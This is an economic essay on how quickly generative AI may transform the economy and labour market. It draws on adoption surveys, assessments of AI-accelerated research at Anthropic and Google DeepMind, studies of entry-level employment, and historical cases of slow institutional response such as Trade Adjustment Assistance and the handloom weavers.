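*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reports a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. By August 2025, about 55 percent used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By comparison, electric lighting had reached 3 percent of homes after twenty years. But homes first had to be wired for electric light, whereas nearly everyone who tried ChatGPT already owned a phone or a computer. The number of users reflects how easy AI is to try and is a poor measure of how much it does.

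The share of work done with AI is a better match for the historical horsepower figures, which measure how much work engines could do. In the same survey, people used generative AI for a little under 6 percent of all working hours. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, about fifteen years after their first use in a factory. By this rough comparison, AI took less than three years to reach a share similar to the one electric motors reached in about fifteen.

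Even this overstates AI's effect, because someone who spends an hour writing a report with a chatbot is still working for that hour. If AI is in use for 6 percent of hours and saves a quarter of that time, it saves about 1.5 percent of labour. Most employers had also not formally adopted it. In the summer of 2025, just under one in ten firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Workers had clearly brought in a lot of it themselves, and an employee using a chatbot changes production far less than redesigning a factory does.

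These surveys are now more than a year old. They count workers' hours, so they miss work that AI agents do on their own, and this gap will grow. Revenue captures some of what they miss, and it suggests continued use, since customers seldom keep paying for a product they have stopped using. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue is still a crude measure of work done, because a price cut can lower it while use is rising, and competition from free models holds prices below what the work is worth.

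If the $100 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026 grew eightfold every year, it would exceed $50 trillion in three years, more than the whole American economy produces. At the 2024 rate, it would take about five years. So within a few years, either the growth of AI revenue will slow sharply or the economy will change radically. Growth in fast-growing industries usually does slow sharply, so these extrapolations are not forecasts. But the early 2030s should show whether Korinek was right.

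### What could make AI faster

Mill owners had to buy an engine to use steam and wait for a cable to use electricity. AI comes through existing networks, so every customer can have a new version on the day its developer releases it. AI companies have to build data centres, which take time and a great deal of electricity, but their customers don't have to build anything. This removes most of the delay in delivery. It doesn't remove the kind of delay that held electricity back after factories had motors, because their layouts didn't suit the new technology.

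Agents might also make AI easier to adopt. Much of the cost of adopting a computer system comes from connecting it to old databases, converting records and rewriting software. Agents can increasingly do this work, whereas steam engines could not help install themselves. But a hospital that reorganises around AI also has to decide which diagnoses need a doctor's signature and who is liable for a mistake. An agent can draft the new rules in a minute, but the hospital's lawyers, doctors and insurers may still take a long time to agree on them.

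AI could also speed up AI research. If it does, capabilities might improve faster and faster, which people in the industry call recursive self-improvement. This is the most dramatic reason to expect a short transition, and two leading companies produced conflicting evidence on it in the autumn of 2026.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not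 the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. If the old pace was 1, AI would then supply about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The tasks have clear right answers, and the best models are running out of ones they can't solve. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

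METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life". But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

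Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about itself a month earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. The company's newest model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

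Then, on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the safety report can both be true, though they seem to conflict, which may partly be because one comes from an interview. If each advance in AI is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, so AI could be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. The term "end-to-end" also matters, because writing code ten times faster saves little time if the code then waits a month for a training run.

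The evidence supports a moderate speed-up of research at one company, on problems with checkable answers. Two of the statement's organisers, Korinek and Cunningham, work at Anthropic and METR, which produced the most favourable evidence. However, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment and published several reasons to doubt its own figure.

Faster research also directly shortens only the time it takes to invent a technology. Suppose that inventing a sufficiently capable AI takes ten years and spreading it through the economy takes another thirty. Doubling the speed of research cuts the total from forty years to thirty-five. For the total to fall to "a few years", AI would also have to spread much faster.

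### What could make AI slower

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in AI capabilities will. They hold this view even though they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a "normal" technology. They also put electricity and the internet in that category, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

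Kapoor and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, which could hold up any drugs that AI discovers. They say the analysis should begin with this bottleneck, where many sceptics end theirs, and they ask whether computer simulation or a different approval process could make testing faster. On this view, the pace of diffusion isn't fixed, and a government that wanted AI's benefits sooner could work on speeding up trials.

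They also have doubts about self-improving AI. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks and researchers who still direct the work. But the acceleration may not carry over to the messier parts of research, or to reorganising a company.

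The usual reply is that sufficiently powerful AI would overcome such obstacles. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes this as part of a "superintelligence perspective". On this view, electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, but superintelligence would do so very shortly after arriving, and a century of technological progress might happen in a decade. Kapoor and colleagues call the view technological determinism and complain that it often ignores organisations and regulators.

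Steam and electricity support different sides of this question, so their history doesn't settle it. Steam spread slowly largely because the engines weren't good enough, and faster research would have brought better boilers sooner. Electricity spread slowly in large part because factories had to be rebuilt, which would have been necessary even with better motors. AI in late 2026 has both problems. The best agents still fail most freelance projects, so some firms are sensibly waiting for better ones. Others could use today's AI much more than they do but haven't reorganised.

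A new firm has nothing to reorganise, though, and can take customers from older firms before they change. That should happen quickly in software, translation and design, where buyers can switch suppliers online, and slowly in hospitals, schools and public administration, where newcomers need licences or can't enter at all. A single date for AI's transformation of "the economy" hides the fact that some occupations could have a few years to adjust and others decades.

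In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, a historical survey for the IMF's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) supports the sceptics by emphasising that steam, electricity and computers all needed new ways of working before they brought economic benefits. He expects the same of AI. But he also supports Korinek, concluding from the experience with computers that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies and that AI will probably affect productivity faster than earlier ones did. He doesn't expect the spectacular growth that some enthusiasts predict, though.

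Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, declined to sign the open letter partly because of its claim about timing. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (McAfee, 2026), he accepts that AI will become radically more powerful and transform the economy, and would have used stronger verbs than "may" and "could". But he considers "vastly shorter" a very strong claim. If it means an unprecedented transformation by 2030, he writes, "I truly don't think so".

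The signatories can answer that they never mentioned 2030. They allow ten years for AI to become more powerful, and the economic effects could follow later. This defends the statement better than it defends Korinek's "few years". McAfee also allows for fast change, since his rewritten version warns that AI's benefits and shocks "might come quickly". His timeline and Brynjolfsson's differ by perhaps a decade, and neither has published a calculation that would show whose is closer.

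DeLong thinks waves of technological upheaval since 1870 have typically taken about 30 years to pass through the economy. He isn't convinced that AI will do it in ten, though he says it might. His main worry is a fast version of what happened to hand textile workers between 1775 and 1850, when machines destroyed the demand for their labour. Even 30 years would be much faster than that.

### Why the number of years matters

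If a technology eliminates 20 percent of existing jobs over 40 years, the economy loses 0.5 percent of its jobs each year. A working life also lasts about 40 years, so if workers are spread evenly across ages, about 2.5 percent retire each year. Employers could shed all the jobs by not replacing some of the people who retire. If the same loss takes five years, 4 percent of jobs disappear each year. Even if employers hired no young people, 1.5 percent of the workforce would have to leave their jobs in mid-career each year, or 7.5 percent over the five years.

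On this calculation, the danger threshold is eight years (20 divided by 2.5). DeLong's 30 years would be comfortable, and even his ten years would be just about manageable.

But the calculation assumes that the losses fall evenly on every occupation. Suppose instead that AI eliminates certain occupations that together employ 20 percent of workers. Only retirements within those occupations would help, because a retiring nurse doesn't make room for a translator unless the translator retrains as a nurse. At 2.5 percent a year, those retirements come to 0.5 percent of the whole workforce. That equals the yearly loss if the occupations disappear evenly over 40 years.

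| Time in which 20% of jobs disappear | Jobs lost each year | Workers who must move in mid-career, if losses are even | The same, if whole occupations disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.5% | none | none |
| 30 years | 0.7% | none | at least 5% |
| 10 years | 2% | none | at least 15% |
| 5 years | 4% | at least 7.5% | at least 17.5% |

In a workforce of 160 million, about the size of the American one, 5 percent is 8 million people and 17.5 percent is 28 million. When whole occupations disappear, going from 30 years (DeLong's normal wave) to ten (the one he thinks might happen) raises the number of people affected in mid-career by 16 million. Going from ten years to five adds only another 4 million. So the signatories' case for a serious problem holds even if the change takes ten years rather than Korinek's "few years."

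The example leaves out young people, and its slower rows look comfortable mostly because fewer of them are hired. Employers normally replace retiring workers, but if losses are spread evenly over ten years, four-fifths of those openings disappear, and the people who would have filled them have to find something else. The example also leaves out ordinary job changes, which are far more common than retirement and let many people leave a shrinking occupation before it collapses. Finally, it spreads the losses smoothly over time, whereas firms often cut jobs during recessions, so a moderate average could hide two or three years of severe losses.

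Most importantly, it includes no new jobs. If AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, nobody has to stay out of work, but a fast transition means many workers must retrain and move. If it doesn't, a fifth of the jobs are gone after 40 years, even if they all disappear painlessly through retirement.

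## Job displacement and what the data show

AI could displace workers who then find other jobs, lower the pay for a skill that remains in use, or cause a lasting shortage of jobs. Warnings about AI and jobs often fail to distinguish these outcomes, which call for different policies. For example, a translator whose agency starts using AI might lose her job and find another, perhaps in a school office. She might keep her job at half the pay, because the agency can now hire people with weaker language skills to check the software's drafts. Or she might lose her job and find nothing, because employers in most other occupations need fewer people too.

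If the translator can find other work, she mainly needs an income while she looks, some training, and perhaps compensation if the new job pays less. None of this helps her if she is still translating at half pay, because unemployment insurance and wage insurance cover only people who have lost a job. *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay for the Digitalist Papers by the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson, proposes wage insurance of this kind. She would need a supplement to low wages, or an income from something other than work.

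If jobs are scarce everywhere, retraining mostly changes who gets the remaining ones, and governments need another way to distribute income. Autor and Thompson would give everyone an ownership stake in productive assets, partly because they fear for democracy if most citizens look like claimants instead of contributors. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather prevent the scarcity. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

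### Two kinds of clerk

Forty years ago, computers seemed likely to eliminate the jobs of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, because both did mostly routine work, which follows explicit rules and is easy to program. Autor and Thompson show that the two occupations then changed in opposite directions.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers took over | Filing and basic arithmetic | Tracking stock and calculating prices |
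| What remained | Complex reconciliation and problem-solving | Mainly counting and stocking |
| Wages | Up 39% | Down 13% |
| Employment | Down 32% | Up 175% |
| Total pay (wages times employment) | Down 5% | Up 139% |

Autor and Thompson explain this with their expertise framework. Every job combines expert tasks with easier ones. Software automated the easier part of the accounting clerk's job, so fewer people could do the remaining work, and their pay rose. It automated the harder part of the inventory clerk's job, so more people qualified and employers could pay less. Automation therefore changes how many people can do a job as well as how many people employers need.

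The larger supply of potential inventory clerks can't fully explain the growth in their jobs, though. Employers would hardly hire nearly three times as many clerks just because each cost 13 percent less. Online shopping also grew enormously over these decades, and Amazon became America's second-largest private employer. The framework explains the fall in clerks' pay better than the rise in their employment.

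Autor and Thompson also studied 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018, and measured expertise by the specialised vocabulary in task descriptions. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent, while employment tended to fall. Losing tasks lowered both wages and employment.

This is why a list of jobs "exposed" to AI doesn't show who will lose. Economists generally call a task exposed if AI has abilities relevant to it. Both clerks would have ranked near the top of a similar list for computers in 1980, but their rankings wouldn't have shown what would happen to their pay.

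Exposure to AI can also affect workers in the same occupation differently. AI takes over routine coding, which leaves senior software engineers with design work but removes the most expert work many junior engineers did. In medicine, the effect depends on licensing law, which exposure scores don't measure. AI that diagnoses illness could lower doctors' pay and raise nurse practitioners' pay, provided the law lets nurse practitioners use it.

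The list also excludes jobs that don't exist yet. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But Autor and Thompson point out that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose expertise has lost its value. For example, displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

### Who could find other work

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, look at how well people could cope with losing a job. Their index of "adaptive capacity" covers 356 occupations with about 96 percent of the American workforce, and gives equal weight to four ingredients:

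- savings that workers could readily spend, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those in other occupations, with extra weight on growing ones
- how many jobs there are per square mile where the workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score.

Exposure and capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity, such as web designers and financial analysts. These workers usually have savings, the component of capacity most closely related to exposure.

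Another 6.1 million highly exposed workers, 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. About 5 million of them work in three occupations: general office clerks, secretaries and administrative assistants, and medical secretaries. The 6.1 million figure is from Manning and Aguirre's final paper; Agrawal and colleagues give 7.2 million in their introduction to the NBER volume.

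Manning and Aguirre stress that the index doesn't predict who will lose a job. It also assumes that the jobs a displaced worker could move to will still exist. If AI learned the same skill across all occupations at once, an analyst with highly transferable skills could face the same risk in every job they moved to. The index also describes people who already work in an occupation, while the clearest signs of trouble so far are among people trying to enter one.

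### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study led by one of the statement's organisers. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). The study divides more than 730 occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracks employment by age within each group.

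*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, an August 2026 update of the results with data to June, reports no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

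Since November 2022, employment of young workers has fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers each had at the start, the exposed occupations now have 89 and the others 110. The 19 percent figure is how far 89 falls below 110, not the share of jobs lost. Nearly half the gap comes from growth in the other occupations, where some of the missing young workers may have taken jobs.

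Fortune (2026) reports that critics offered other explanations. Google economists blamed higher interest rates, and others blamed remote work or overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. The gap also kept widening well after interest rates peaked.

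The weaknesses the researchers acknowledge are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the groups had begun to diverge before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they now depend more on the exact method. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

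The pattern also fits Autor and Thompson's framework poorly. They expected AI to lower entry-level pay for software engineers while possibly raising employment, because more people could do the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI and little change in base pay. AI may have reduced the amount of junior work, not just made it easier, or employers may find it simpler to cancel a vacancy than to cut starting pay.

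Other researchers have also found worse outcomes for entry-level workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a similar result on junior employment by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by degree subject. Among those who studied the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. This suggests that many of the young people missing from exposed occupations are working, but for less money.

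In a November 2026 report on white-collar workers of all ages, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (a group co-founded by Gina Raimondo, who signed the statement) estimate that America has 1.5 million, or about 4.5 percent, fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would imply. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers think that employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying them off, but they warn that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. An old trend is also an unreliable guide to how many jobs there should be, and more than half of the 1.5 million are jobs that the trend predicted but employers never created.

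### Studies that find little effect

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for AI's effect on the whole labour market by measuring how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They reasoned that large-scale automation would shrink the share of workers in the jobs most at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes the result as broad stability. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the method can easily miss a fall in junior hiring, because a company that keeps its fifty programmers and cancels five trainee posts hardly changes the national mix of occupations.

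In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the group that worries people most. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Graduate unemployment didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

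This finding and the Census paper's can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. Fairlie and Wu study unemployment among all recent graduates, including nurses and teachers, so higher unemployment in a few subjects has less effect on the overall rate. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed. Household surveys include few recent graduates, so they can miss a modest increase in unemployment.

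In *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (2026), Ara Kharazian of the payments company Ramp combines its customers' spending records with workforce data for more than 21,000 American firms. Kharazian finds that firms increased their headcount by 10.2 percent in the two years after adopting AI. Firms that spent heavily on AI accounted for all of the gain, and their entry-level headcount grew by 12 percent.

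The evidence does not fully support the title. The firms that adopted AI were already larger and growing faster, and many had venture capital. Even if AI caused their growth, they may have taken business from competitors. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people. If the one with AI grows to 110 and its rival shrinks to 80, total employment falls by 5 percent. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) use a model that separates a firm's general growth after adopting AI from changes in the tasks it needs each type of worker to do. The distinction matters because a firm can grow and still need a smaller proportion of junior workers.

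There is also some evidence of falling pay without job loss. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and they found no effect on employment. This is the reverse of the pattern in the payroll data, where employment fell and base pay hardly moved. The losses were largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, which is odd because most researchers find the highest exposure in well-paid jobs. One result from an investment firm doesn't settle the matter, but it shows why researchers need to measure pay as well as employment.

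### Productivity and workers' share

If AI were replacing many workers while output held up, output per hour would rise. A firm that makes the same amount with 2 percent fewer hours gets about 2 percent more from each hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Some of the growth would have happened without AI, so large-scale replacement is unlikely.

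Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and signed the July statement, reads the evidence similarly. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), he calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent counting the stock market boom that came with it. Much of AI's visible contribution to the economy has therefore come from investment in it, not from its use.

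Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). This labour share is on course to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. If AI had lowered it by replacing workers, productivity should have risen more. AI could also lower it by holding down pay, as Edlich and Slok believe it has, but it's impossible to tell from the labour share alone whether this happened or profits rose for some other reason.

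### What economists expect

The Wall Street Journal asked sixteen economists about AI's effect on jobs for *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*, published on 9 June 2026. Eight said AI would cause no net change in the number of jobs, and five expected a net loss. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar, who took part in the survey, counts two who expected net growth, while Platformer counts three. All the economists agreed that AI would raise productivity.

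These answers are hard to interpret because the question didn't specify a time frame. Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, voted for net loss alongside Acemoglu, Restrepo, Rebecca Henderson and Justin Wolfers. But he was thinking fifty years ahead, and he expects AI to make people rich enough, through cheaper goods and income from capital, that more of them choose not to work. He doesn't expect most people to be unable to find work. Higher wages make an extra hour of work more rewarding, but income from shares or a government payment doesn't, so people who receive it have less reason to keep working. Chandar also fears a difficult transition before that prosperity arrives.

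In mid-2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, asked its panel of economists how AI would affect American employment over the next year. Fifty-two percent expected at least a mild drag, 35 percent expected a net gain and 13 percent expected no effect. Yet the panel's average forecast had unemployment rising only slightly, from 4.29 percent in July 2026 to 4.38 percent in June 2027, or by about 150,000 people in a workforce of 160 million.

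The Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, traces the wider disagreement to when AI will reliably do many work tasks and how strong and fast job creation will be. It places Korinek and Amodei among the "alarmed"; Acemoglu, Kapoor and Narayanan among the "patient"; and Autor, with an asterisk, among the "excited". Autor and Thompson were highly confident that most adults in 2030 would work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but were less sure about 2040 and 2050.

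Economists seem to be growing more concerned about AI's effect on jobs. According to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, most still see little evidence that AI is disrupting the job market, but they no longer dismiss the threat.

### What job loss costs

Even if enough new jobs appear, displacement can do lasting damage. In the research that Manning and Aguirre review, displaced workers' earnings can remain lower for more than a decade, and their incomes can be unstable for 15 to 20 years. Researchers have also found higher death rates among displaced workers. Much of this evidence comes from factory closures and mass layoffs, which leave many people in one area looking for work at the same time.

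Displaced workers who move to more skilled jobs catch up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who move to less skilled ones never do. One study found that, four years after mass layoffs, workers aged 51 to 65 still had employment rates 3.4 percentage points lower, while those under 50 had lost virtually nothing. The evidence on education is contradictory. In one study, displacement cut wages by 20 percent for graduates and only 3 percent for high-school dropouts, but a Swedish study found that more educated workers lost less.

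Young people can suffer lasting harm without being laid off. People who graduate during a recession can earn less for years. If AI causes a similar shortage of first jobs, some of the people it harms will never appear in the layoff figures.

The surge of Chinese imports after 1990 shows how such losses can persist in whole communities. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets that made different goods and so faced different levels of Chinese competition. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to these imports. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), they found that the hardest-hit places still had lower employment and income per person in 2019, nearly a decade after the surge had levelled off. Throughout this period, the government ran Trade Adjustment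 Assistance, a programme for workers who lost jobs to imports.

AI probably won't displace workers in the same places that imports did. Manning and Aguirre find that workers with high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt are spread fairly evenly across the country. In 90 percent of metropolitan areas, between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of workers are in occupations that combine the two. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals. A displaced secretary is therefore less likely than a displaced furniture worker to live in a town where the main employer has closed. But AI could affect many kinds of office work at once, whereas imports mostly hurt manufacturing, so people who lost those jobs could look for work in offices.

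### What quiet figures can hide

National figures rule out mass unemployment caused by AI so far. If AI had left even 2 percent of the workforce looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would be nearly 50 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. If those people had stopped looking, the employment rate would have fallen instead. In the essay that DeLong republished, Noah Smith shows that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24, those aged 25 to 54, and young graduates are about the same as before ChatGPT.

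Harm to a small group could easily go unnoticed in the same figures. Suppose young workers in exposed occupations would normally hold 3 percent of all jobs. A 19 percent shortfall would then be less than 0.6 percent of employment, and if most of those affected found other work, the national rate would barely move. It would move even less if AI lowered people's pay but they kept their jobs.

Many American manufacturing workers had already lost their jobs to Chinese imports by 2006 and 2007, when US unemployment averaged 4.6 percent. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, estimates total job losses from these imports at 2.0 to 2.4 million between 1999 and 2011, or about 1.5 percent of American employment.

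Today's figures also can't show what more capable AI will do. The payroll data end in June 2026, and most of them describe employers using chatbots, not agents that can finish a freelance project alone. A firm that has just stopped hiring trainees may later create other junior jobs or replace experienced staff, and its payroll this year looks the same in either case.

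## How long institutions take to adapt

If the employment figures do worsen, governments will have to notice, agree on a law, build the offices and computer systems to run it, and get help to the people affected. The premise of lag is that this process takes a long time. Some steps are much faster than others, but one slow step is enough to leave people without help.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, shows how long help can take to arrive even when people see a problem coming. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) traces it to 1954, when the president of the steelworkers' union proposed it to a government commission on trade. The commission rejected the idea 16 to 1. Congress passed a version in 1962 as part of President Kennedy's plan to lower tariffs. Over the next six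 years or so, the tariff commission received 26 requests for help and approved none. Congress had written strict conditions, and officials interpreted them even more strictly. The first approvals came in November 1969.

Agreeing on the law took eight years, and making it work took another seven. Trade Adjustment Assistance still wasn't ready when Chinese imports surged decades later. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* that where exposure to Chinese imports rose by $1,000 per worker, government transfers rose by about $58 per person. Well under a dollar of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Most came from medical, disability and other programmes unrelated to trade.

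A programme can also weaken after it starts working. Officials approved 81 percent of applications in 1980 but fewer than 15 percent in each of the next two years, after the Reagan administration became stricter. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

### The handloom weavers

British cotton weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1807, and the House of Commons turned them down the next year. Their pay was falling mostly because war disrupted exports and too many people had entered the trade. Britain still had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, but it had about 100,000 by 1833. In Bolton, a weaver who had earned roughly 25 shillings a week in 1805 could expect about 9 in 1820 and 6 in 1830. Food prices also fell after 1815, so living standards fell less than these figures suggest, but the loss was still severe.

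Parliament knew about the handloom weavers' situation. A select committee heard their evidence in 1834 and 1835, and a royal commission studied them from 1837 to 1841. The commission concluded that the state could do little except warn them to "flee from the trade", which most had already done. The number of handloom weavers fell from more than 200,000 in the 1820s to perhaps 40,000 by 1850.

The government could have helped the weavers earlier. It had collected an income tax from 1799 until Parliament abolished it in 1816, and parishes in parts of southern England already topped up low wages. A minimum wage might have backfired by making power looms more attractive, but income support would not have. But the weavers lacked political power. Manchester had no member of Parliament until 1832, and few weavers could vote even then.

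Parliament passed some laws for the mills but neglected to enforce them. It limited the working hours of child apprentices in 1802 and of other children in cotton mills in 1819. It didn't create a paid inspectorate until 1833, with four inspectors for the whole country.

Workers in general also waited a long time for higher living standards. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years wages grew faster than output. Allen's explanation for the pause is mainly economic, although people often cite it as proof that institutions adapted too slowly. He argues that new machines raised the demand for capital, profits took a larger share of income, and wages caught up once owners had invested enough of those profits. Daron Acemoglu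 and Simon Johnson give much more weight to unions, the vote and factory laws in *Power and Progress* (2023). The weavers are better evidence of slow institutions than the national wage figures, because Parliament repeatedly considered their case and declined to act.

### Taxes and pensions that came late

Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School commented on Korinek and Lockwood's tax paper at the 2025 NBER conference. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he lists four great innovations in public finance and says each came, "sometimes belatedly", in response to a major shift in the economy. He dates the innovations only roughly. The other dates in the table show how much earlier some governments acted than others.

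| Innovation | Weinzierl's period | Some first dates | Was earlier action feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare state | Late 19th century | German health insurance 1883; British unemployment insurance 1911; American unemployment insurance and pensions 1935 | Yes, at least for Britain and America, which could have copied Germany |
| Personal income tax | Early 20th century | Britain 1799, and continuously since 1842; United States 1862, and again in 1913 | Yes |
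| Larger estate and wealth taxes | Mid-20th century | British estate duty 1894; American estate tax 1916 | Yes, by raising the rates of existing taxes |
| Value-added tax | Later 20th century | France 1954; Britain 1973 | Only in part, because firms must keep and submit good records |

The American income tax is a clear case of delay without a technical obstacle. Congress taxed incomes during the Civil War, let the tax expire in 1872 and passed a new one in 1894. The Supreme Court struck that down in 1895, and it took until 1913 to amend the Constitution. Even then, few people paid. The number of taxpayers rose from about 4 million in 1939 to over 40 million in 1945, as the government needed money for the war and employers began deducting the tax from wages.

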